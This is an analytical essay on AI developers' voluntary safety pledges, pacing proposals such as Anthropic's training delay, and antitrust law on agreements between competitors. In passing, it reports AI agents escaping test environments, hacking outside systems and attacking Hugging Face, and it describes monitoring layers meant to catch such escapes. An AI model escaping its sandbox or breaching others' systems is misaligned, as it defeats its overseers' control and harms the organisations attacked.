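On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

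Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects including alignment. Reassigning them may be a larger sacrifice than the six-week delay. Investors did not seem alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. However, the company had been listed for less than two weeks, and one day's price is weak evidence of why people bought the shares.

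Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can begin the postponed run with better methods and make up most of the time.

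Those two to three days measure only how much later dangerous AI would arrive. The six weeks could still bring a large benefit if Anthropic uses them to prevent the theft of its model. But such a small delay to capabilities also suggests that Anthropic gave up little of its competitive position, so the decision is only weak evidence that it would accept a serious loss for safety.

Amodei's second step was a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment and has not promised to continue it throughout the time when AI research speeds up.

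Lifland estimates that, if it did continue, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model and found that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would arrive 37 days later. Researchers lose little during each wait because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

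Amodei wants a law requiring every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If only Anthropic waits, a rival could reach these milestones first, so the world may gain less than Anthropic loses.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes that getting from the start of rapid self-improvement to extremely capable AI would take six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, even if all research stopped during them.

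OpenAI supported the general idea but did not immediately match either step. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay the same day, proposing shared safety standards for stronger models and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports no new delay at OpenAI, which had paused training in September.

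### Why developers slowed down alone

These companies slowed down without an agreement, which they should not have done if dropping safeguards were always the better choice, as in the prisoner's dilemma. One explanation is that the steps did little harm to their business. Another is that a further accident could hurt a developer more than a short pause would, through lawsuits, lost customers or new laws. Neither explanation requires much trust between rivals, so the pauses of 2026 don't show that developers would accept a long or commercially damaging one alone. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies said in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally.

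Rivals also had no easy way to check what a pause involved. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and was going to spend the next six weeks refining them anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. The risk of exposure may deter an outright lie, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would need to know how much computing power Anthropic had taken away from capability research.

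Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar point about the summer's pauses, telling Fortune (2026) that developers needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" rather than separate decisions to slow down after something had gone wrong. He also wanted them to use the extra time to install serious preventive controls, which he thought were still missing.

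## Joint pledges from 2023 to the White House Accord of 2026

A joint pledge avoids one risk of slowing down alone, because every signatory takes on the same burden at the same time. But any company that dislikes the draft can refuse to sign it, which limits how much the others can promise together.

### Why a common text tends to be weak

Usually a government invites the companies, somebody circulates a draft, and each company asks for changes until it is willing to sign. If the host wants every leading company to sign, the least willing company can veto any term in the draft.

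Suppose six firms' safety practices score 7, 6, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The two highest-scoring firms would each sign a pledge that required one point more than their current score, and the other four would each accept two points more.

| Score the text demands | Firms that sign | Total improvement | Weakest firm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 points | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 points | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 point | 0 |

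A text that all six firms will sign can require no more than 2, which adds nothing new for the four strongest. It still does as much total good as the text that requires 4, and it is the only one of the three that improves the weakest firm. The best argument for a weak common text is that improving the weakest firm may matter more than anything the strong firms could add if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

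The argument assumes that the strong firms keep their current practices. If the three strongest cut theirs to the 2 points the text requires, they would lose a combined 10 points, more than three times what the others gained. A manager who wants to save money can defend such a cut more easily when the company is still keeping a promise the government has praised.

A government can get a stronger text by threatening to pass a law if the talks fail, since a reluctant company must then compare the pledge with the law. The companies can also agree on vague wording that each interprets in its own way. A few willing companies can instead make a pledge among themselves, though even two may fail to agree. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to a deal earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models.

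### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first of these pledges at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies, including NVIDIA and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They would test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and make it easier for outsiders to report flaws. They would also help people recognise AI-generated content, publish their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with major social problems. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than the best then available, so they did not apply to products already on sale. The companies meant the promises to last until similar regulation came into force.

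*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only 53 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

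A zero for security means that the researchers found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still have protected its weights, and it may reasonably hide the details of its defences from thieves. But a customer or official can't tell a secure company that stays silent from one that has done nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

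High scores also do not show that the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI published a report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it promised to publish such information. To estimate the pledge's effect, someone would have to compare signatories with similar companies that never signed, or with their own conduct before they signed.

### A deadline at Seoul

Sixteen companies, including developers from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. They promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

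On paper this is a much stronger promise than anything in the 2023 text. But each company chose its own thresholds, so a reluctant company could sign without accepting anyone else's idea of an intolerable risk. This is partly why the frameworks vary so widely in strictness.

By December 2025, ten of the sixteen signatories had published a framework. IBM, Samsung and Mistral were among the six that had not. METR's count of twelve also includes Magic and NVIDIA, which had not signed at the summit.

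The Paris summit deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish frameworks, but it had much less influence on what they wrote. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published their first frameworks in the first half of February 2025, just before or during the summit. Rivalry with Anthropic can't easily explain why six companies in such different markets acted within days of each other. xAI released only a draft, which it promised to complete within three months but didn't finish until August.

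### From the July statement to Amodei's proposal

In 2026 the demand for a new agreement came partly from inside the companies. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, employees described the competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them (267) anonymous, according to a copy of the list. The total later reached 1,386. Some of the anonymous signatories may have feared their employers' reaction, although there are other reasons to sign anonymously.

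The government already had its own voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier systems, under an executive order of 2 June, but the White House had not published the terms. On 9 September, AI policy advocates wrote to Trump, asking him to release them and objecting to the confidential process (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy may help a government get franker answers from a company, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing what the company has promised or whether it has kept its promise.

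Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. In it, he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a group of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could do catastrophic harm. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

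He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models are far more informative, so even an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. This depends on whether researchers use the time well and whether lessons from today's models apply to stronger ones.

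His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
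- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals, and Amodei asked governments to make other frontier companies match it. He cited the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The AI version is somewhat weaker because a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can dismiss them, unlike a bank with its government supervisor, although doing so would attract attention.

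Embedded evaluators could make the other two steps easier. In the earlier example of conditional promises, cooperation ended because one firm mistakenly believed its rival had dropped a safeguard. An evaluator inside each company could correct that mistake without revealing either company's secrets to the other. The evaluators would also make false promises much riskier.

Limits on speed are harder to agree on because they affect companies unequally. A common pace tends to preserve the current ranking, which suits the leader better than a company that hopes to catch up. A company in third place might agree to strict audit requirements and still refuse any limit on how fast it can train models.

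### The White House Accord

Trump hosted the heads of the leading American AI companies at the White House on 29 September. Many of them had already called for a slowdown in AI development after several incidents with AI agents, according to PBS News' *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development* (2026). The meeting led to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

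The Accord concerns AI in general, although its title uses the term "super intelligence". On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) confirms that the title uses the term in this broad sense.

The document has one page of terms and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for NVIDIA. Brockman signed for OpenAI, whose chief executive was speaking at its developer conference that day.

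Mascellino sets out the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

| Layer | Who is responsible | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The teams running the controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
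| 2 | A separate internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from all the others and ensure that the company fixes the problems |

Under the Accord, if an agent finds a gap in its test environment and contacts an outside server, the company's monitoring should detect this and stop the agent. The internal team should then check how quickly the alarm sounded and whether engineers closed the gap. The outside auditor should judge whether the monitoring would catch a similar escape, and the board committee should step in if managers don't fix the problem.

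The example resembles incidents that had already happened. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the safety teams might have learned of those warnings earlier, but it would still have had to be willing to overrule the executives.

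### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord sets no deadlines, no thresholds for dangerous abilities and no penalties. Without thresholds, the auditor judges a company's controls largely against the company's own aims for them. If a company decides that its monitoring should catch half of all unauthorised actions, and it does, the controls are working as intended. A stricter company that aims for 99 per cent but catches 90 would get a worse report.

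The auditors report to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish their findings. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in the 2023 commitments. An unpublished independent audit can still improve safety if the directors act on it, but customers, recruits and rivals can't respond to results they don't see.

The promise may still have some legal force. If a signatory told customers that independent auditors had checked its controls when none had, it could face a claim like California's against OpenAI over misleading assurances. A company that did less than the Accord recommends but never described its controls to anyone would be harder to sue.

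The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could use these meetings to fill in missing details, such as what an auditor must test and how often, or they could equally adopt whatever the most reluctant company already does. Meetings between competitors also carry an antitrust risk, and a class action already alleges an agreement to slow AI development.

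Company leaders described the Accord as unfinished. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", as Basu reports. Zuckerberg also called it a start and "an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). These descriptions are roughly what one would expect for a text written so that every company could accept it. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as more of an achievement, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

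The accord sets no limit on speed, and its host, Trump, may have been more reluctant to set one than any of the companies. He had resisted calls for new AI safety rules, and on the day of the signing he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. The companies therefore had little reason to fear a strict law if they signed a weak pledge. The accord does include a statement that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Antitrust law gave the companies another reason to leave out limits on speed, whatever each of them wanted.

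### Whom the Accord binds further

All six signatories had already joined at least one earlier pledge and published a safety framework, so the usual defence of a weak text, that it brings in companies which had promised nothing, doesn't fit the Accord well. Amazon and Microsoft had also done both but did not sign. The table also lists the governance scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the six companies' frameworks in 2025. These scores cover many of the same topics as the Accord's last three layers.

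| Signatory | White House commitments of 2023 | Signed at the Seoul summit | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 49% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 35% |
| NVIDIA | Yes | No | 23% |
| xAI | No | Yes | 16% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Google | Yes | Yes | 12% |

The Accord requires the least change from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had already promised a yearly outside review, and embedded evaluators would see far more than a visiting auditor. OpenAI already had a board committee for safety, but its promise of independent evaluation covered only some launches, so a standing outside audit of its controls would be new.

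Google, Meta and xAI would have to change more to meet the Accord. Google had recently made its framework vaguer about oversight, and xAI had made its own vaguer about outside testing. If xAI treats the Accord as a firm promise, it would have to add an independent auditor and a board committee. Meta had refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's Code of Practice, which is much more detailed than the Accord and is backed by a regulator. Meta's decision to sign the Accord is some evidence that a company can accept a less demanding agreement after rejecting a stricter one.

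NVIDIA differs from the other signatories because it makes most of its money from chips, while the Accord's controls apply to companies that train and deploy frontier models. It also releases its own models, but the Accord places no obligations on it as the supplier of the chips that the other signatories use to train theirs.

These comparisons rest on frameworks from 2025, and several companies have revised theirs since. They also cover only public promises. Google, for example, may have had thorough internal audits that it never described, in which case the Accord would change its public commitments more than its conduct.

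### After the signing

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Although the Accord is voluntary, a group this senior could press companies to show that they had appointed auditors.

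Shared standards seem to have advanced slowly. Two months after the signing, Altman and Brockman were still proposing common safety standards for stronger models, which suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on them in their meetings. Anthropic made the clearest sacrifice of the autumn when it delayed its next training run, but it did so by its own decision and went beyond the Accord's terms.

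Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators is easier to check than the Accord. Outsiders can ask who the evaluators are, whether they can see training as well as finished models, and whether they may publish criticism without the company's permission. None of the twelve frameworks of 2025 included a promise to let evaluators publish freely. If Anthropic allows this and a rival follows to win staff or customers, that would be better evidence of a race to the top than the six signatures on the Accord.

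### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry tried something similar after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. All chemical companies lost public trust, so the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to adopt it. The programme set out codes of good practice in areas such as preventing pollution and responding to emergencies. In its early years it had no explicit penalties and did not require outsiders to check compliance.

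In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether the programme worked. They used the federal government's Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each factory's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business. This let them compare members with non-members and follow both from before the programme began.

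Members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. Companies that polluted more than their industry peers were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had more to gain from a respectable label. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, since a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving others to do the work.

The study counts against the hope that a shared code and peer pressure are enough by themselves. It doesn't prove that joining made companies worse, because members differed from non-members in other ways that may have slowed their progress.

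The Accord is stronger than early Responsible Care in that it calls for outside auditors from the start, while the chemical association added compulsory outside certification only later. But the Accord is weaker in that its members' conduct is harder to check. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies' conduct with their promises because the law required factories to publish their emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. AI developers publish much less about what goes wrong in training and testing. California says it had to investigate to learn how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

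## When antitrust law forbids agreements about safety

A joint pledge by AI developers is an agreement between competitors, and antitrust law can forbid it even if its purpose is to protect the public. The main rule in the United States is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", though courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and customers can all bring cases. A customer who wins normally receives three times the loss.

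A court first asks whether the companies made an agreement. If they did, it asks whether the agreement is of a kind that courts always condemn. If not, the court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, excluding some kinds of benefit.

### Agreement or parallel conduct

Companies may act alike as long as each decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone subscribers sued regional phone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding. Plaintiffs must state facts that suggest an actual agreement, and parallel conduct alone isn't enough.

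But companies can agree without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. The letter named all eight, so each knew the others had received it, and they accepted its main demands. The Supreme Court held that this was enough to infer an agreement.

Courts also ask whether a company's action would make sense if its rivals didn't do the same. If a safeguard costs a developer $10 million and wins it $15 million of business, the developer has a good reason to adopt it alone, so adopting it doesn't suggest an agreement. Now suppose a release delay would cost a developer $50 million unless its rivals also delayed. If four developers announced the same delay within a week, a judge might well suspect that they had talked.

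Employees of AI developers have said publicly that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. The stronger that pressure is, the more a simultaneous slowdown looks like the result of an agreement. A developer's own accident would be an innocent explanation for slowing down, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had accidents in the summer of 2026.

The subscribers who sued four developers that September over an alleged agreement to slow down accept this distinction. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they don't object to each company deciding on its own to slow down.

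OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), by Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, analyses this promise. OpenAI could stop competing without anyone's consent, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, and the two would then have an agreement to limit what they sell.

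A promise to pause if rivals also pause is harder to classify. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. As long as nobody responds, this is only a statement of Anthropic's plans. If rivals reply that they accept and then slow down, it begins to resemble the cinema manager's letter.

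### Outright condemnation and the rule of reason

Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without considering the companies' reasons for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide customers or limit output usually fall into this group, because experience has shown that they almost always harm competition. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms and benefits to competition. They can also use a shortened analysis, called a "quick look", for agreements that are obviously harmful but less familiar.

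Suppose six developers agree on one test for biological risks, and a start-up sues because the test costs $2 million. Under the rule of reason, the start-up must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by keeping small companies out. The developers can reply that a shared test lets buyers compare models. The start-up can then try to show that a $100,000 test would inform buyers equally well. If the developers had instead agreed on a price for their models, the court would not have considered their justifications.

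Courts sometimes decline to treat an output limit as automatically illegal when the product couldn't exist without cooperation. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because teams need common rules to play each other. It still found the limit unlawful. AI developers would struggle to use this argument even to get rule-of-reason review of a pause, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

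### What counts as a benefit

The most important precedent for safety agreements is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from discussing prices with a potential customer until the customer had chosen an engineer. The rule applied regardless of how complicated the project was or how well the customer knew the business. The society argued that engineers competing on price would do inferior work and endanger the public.

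The trial court didn't investigate whether that was true, and the Supreme Court agreed that it didn't need to. The Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint under the rule of reason by assuming "that competition itself is unreasonable." Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the Court made no exception for engineers, although their mistakes can kill people. An industry that thinks competition is too dangerous must ask Congress for an exception.

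The decision did leave room for narrower rules, since ethical norms can promote competition. The society could ask the trial court to allow a guideline aimed at deceptively low bids. Unlike a ban on bidding, which prevents customers from comparing prices at all, a rule against lying about a bridge's cost helps them choose between engineers.

The same distinction matters for AI. If developers agree to publish their test results in a common format, buyers can compare models more easily, which helps competition. Now suppose the developers agree to delay their next models by three months. The delay costs subscribers $200 million, but it lowers by 1 percentage point the chance of a disaster that would cost outsiders $100 billion. That reduction is worth $1 billion on average, five times the cost of the delay. But the $1 billion benefit comes from reducing competition and goes to people who buy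 nothing from the developers, so a court that follows *Professional Engineers* may consider only the $200 million cost.

Antitrust experts disagree about how far the precedent reaches. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of unnamed specialists. One thinks the case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition at all, and warns that accepting safety as an excuse would invite companies to offer many other social goals as excuses. Another thinks the ordinary rule of reason can handle the cooperation developers currently need.

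Felstead believes that courts are unlikely to accept the argument that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry. He sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people outside any transaction. But collapsing bridges also kill people who never hired the engineer, so a developer would have to persuade a judge that the scale of the danger changes the legal principle.

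### Setting standards and lobbying

Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts usually judge this under the rule of reason because a common standard can help buyers. But companies with money at stake may control the result. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal to allow plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies had followed the association's voting rules and said that plastic was a fire hazard, but the Supreme Court let the jury's verdict against them stand.

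Developers that sell access to their models could do something similar by voting for a safety test that no open-weight model can pass. The test might be sound, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The test would be easier to defend if independent experts wrote it, makers of open-weight models had a fair hearing, and nobody recruited voters. A contributor to the Chamber of Commerce's collection recalls "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

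Companies have much more freedom when they lobby. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railways had campaigned together for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law doesn't prohibit competitors from jointly asking the government to act, even if they want to damage a rival. Under *Noerr*, developers could jointly ask Congress to require the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei wants. If Congress refused, *Noerr* wouldn't protect a private agreement between them to wait 60 days.

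Official encouragement doesn't protect them either. In a letter to a senator, the U.S. Department of Justice (2020) cited a 1940 ruling in which the Supreme Court said that government employees who "winked at" an agreement couldn't make it lawful. A state can sometimes protect companies by regulating them itself, but not by merely endorsing a private agreement. The president's role as host therefore doesn't make the White House Accord or its signatories' regular meetings immune. It probably makes a federal case less likely while he is in office, but subscribers and state attorneys general can still sue on their own.

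### Article 101 in Europe

The EU's equivalent of section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) explains that Article 101 covers any foreign company with customers in the EU, which includes the leading American developers. Fines can reach 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €5 billion for a company with sales of €50 billion, and private claims can cost far more than the fine.

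Article 101(1) prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as those that limit technical development. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. A company can rely on the exception in Article 101(3) if the agreement improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

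Hua and Belfield examined fourteen kinds of cooperation between AI companies, including information exchange, standard setting and OpenAI's promise to assist a rival. They concluded that none should raise serious concerns if the companies structure it carefully. Companies can design the cooperation so that it doesn't restrict competition, or show that it meets the conditions for an exemption.

This is more optimistic than Felstead's view of American law, partly because Hua and Belfield set out to find lawful versions of each proposal. Article 101(3) also gives companies a clearer list of what to prove. A delay would still be hard to justify under it, because the developers would have to show that slower releases promote progress and benefit their own customers, and that no milder measure would achieve the same benefits. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines accept some benefits to wider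 society, but only where the customers who are harmed largely belong to the group that benefits.

### The American smog case of 1969

Carmakers' cooperation on safety has raised concerns about collusion more than once. American carmakers worked together on pollution controls with the federal government's encouragement, according to Time magazine. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of having used that cooperation to delay the controls from as early as 1953.

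The companies had shared patents under a 1955 agreement. Such sharing can spread an invention quickly, but it also removes much of the reward for inventing something first. *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*, a 1970 case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment and in buying other people's patents.

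A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The companies then negotiated for eight months and settled without admitting they had broken the law. Several states, cities and counties asked the court to require a trial or an admission, which would have helped them claim triple damages. The judge refused and approved the settlement in October 1969.

According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States*, the settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about pollution controls or conspiring to present a united front to regulators. The court later relaxed these terms in the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which allowed lawful joint research and joint statements to regulators. It still prohibited the companies from agreeing to delay installation or promising one another not to file their own statements.

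No court ever decided whether the carmakers had conspired, so the case doesn't establish what the law forbids. It does show that the Justice Department was willing to treat an agreement to delay a safety improvement as an antitrust violation. The 1982 terms also suggest that AI developers could develop a monitoring system together, but that each should decide for itself when to install it and what to tell regulators.

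### Europe's diesel case of 2021

The European Commission brought a more specific case against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, whose diesel cars injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. From June 2009 to October 2014, the carmakers coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills, according to a Commission letter about *Case AT.40178* (2021). They also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use.

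A car with a small tank can't use much AdBlue without frequent refills. If every company fits a similar tank, none has to worry about a rival advertising a much cleaner car. EUbusiness reports that the Commission found the companies had removed their uncertainty about whether a rival would clean exhaust beyond the legal requirements. DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021) reports that Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, said the companies had the technology to do better.

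The Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2021). The Commission cut all the fines by 20 per cent because this was the first time it had found a cartel concerning only technical development. BMW called the case "uncharted territory for antitrust law", according to CarExpert, and objected that the Commission had still calculated the fine much as it would for price-fixing.

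For AI developers, the cooperation that the Commission left alone may be more useful than the fines. Its competition department listed eight kinds and explained why it saw no reason to investigate them further:

- The carmakers had written minimum quality requirements for parts, but each could demand more.
- They had standardised the opening through which drivers refill the tank, which let drivers use any bottle or pump and did not make the cleaning less effective.
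- They had discussed how much AdBlue filling stations would need. The department accepted this as long as they shared only anonymous, combined figures.
- They had prepared a common position on future laws. They could use it to influence legislation but not to coordinate what they sold.

A minimum that companies may exceed can raise the weakest firm's standard without holding back the strongest. The agreement on tank sizes was different because it limited how far any of the companies would exceed the legal standard. An agreement to test every model for at least four weeks would resemble the lawful requirements for parts, while an agreement not to test for more than four weeks would resemble the one on tank sizes.

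### California's deal with four carmakers

Carmakers can also attract an investigation by promising more than the law requires. In July 2019, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen announced a deal with California on emissions standards stricter than those the federal government was preparing. President Trump attacked the deal on Twitter on 21 August. The next day, the political leadership of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division told staff to open an investigation, according to *Testimony of John W. Elias* (2020), a whistleblower's statement to Congress by one of the division's lawyers.

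The Justice Department denied that politics had influenced it and said that it had begun studying press reports in early August. It pointed out that the four companies had signed in a single block, under the words "we all agree". The department wrote that the companies might have broken the law, whatever their purpose, if they had promised one another to meet the stricter standards. Elias also mentions an earlier staff analysis, so in both accounts some work came before the tweets, but the accounts differ on why that work became an investigation.

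In October, the four companies said that each had made its own agreement with California and that they had no agreement with one another. They confirmed this under oath in November. Elias says that a colleague then expected the case to close by Thanksgiving, but the leadership told staff to examine California's plan to buy cars only from companies that met its standards. *U.S. ends antitrust probe of four automakers over California emissions deal* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that the department closed the investigation in February 2020 without taking action.

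The deal's structure protected the companies, because four separate promises to a state are much safer than one promise among four competitors, even if the words are the same. The Accord's shared page of signatures raises a similar question about who promised what to whom, although its terms don't limit what its signatories may sell. The case also shows that a company can face months of investigation without having broken the law, and that enforcement may depend on whether the government likes the agreement's goal.

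### Seven acts ranked by legal risk

The ranking, from safest to riskiest, is a judgment based on the cases above, because no court has ruled on any of these acts by AI developers.

| Rank | Act | Agreement between rivals? | Likely treatment in the US | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying a rival's policy | No | Outside section 1 | Very low |
| 2 | Sharing incident data | Usually | Rule of reason | Low |
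| 3 | Joint evaluations | Yes | Rule of reason | Low |
| 4 | A common testing standard | Yes | Rule of reason | Low to moderate |
| 5 | An agreed release delay | Yes | Possibly condemned outright | High |
| 6 | An agreed limit on capability growth | Yes | Possibly condemned outright | High |
| 7 | An agreement not to exceed a minimum safeguard | Yes | Possibly condemned outright, with little defence under the rule of reason | Highest |

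A developer does not enter an agreement by copying a rival's published framework, even if it copies a weaker rule to avoid being at a disadvantage. The antitrust risk rises if the two companies discuss the change beforehand.

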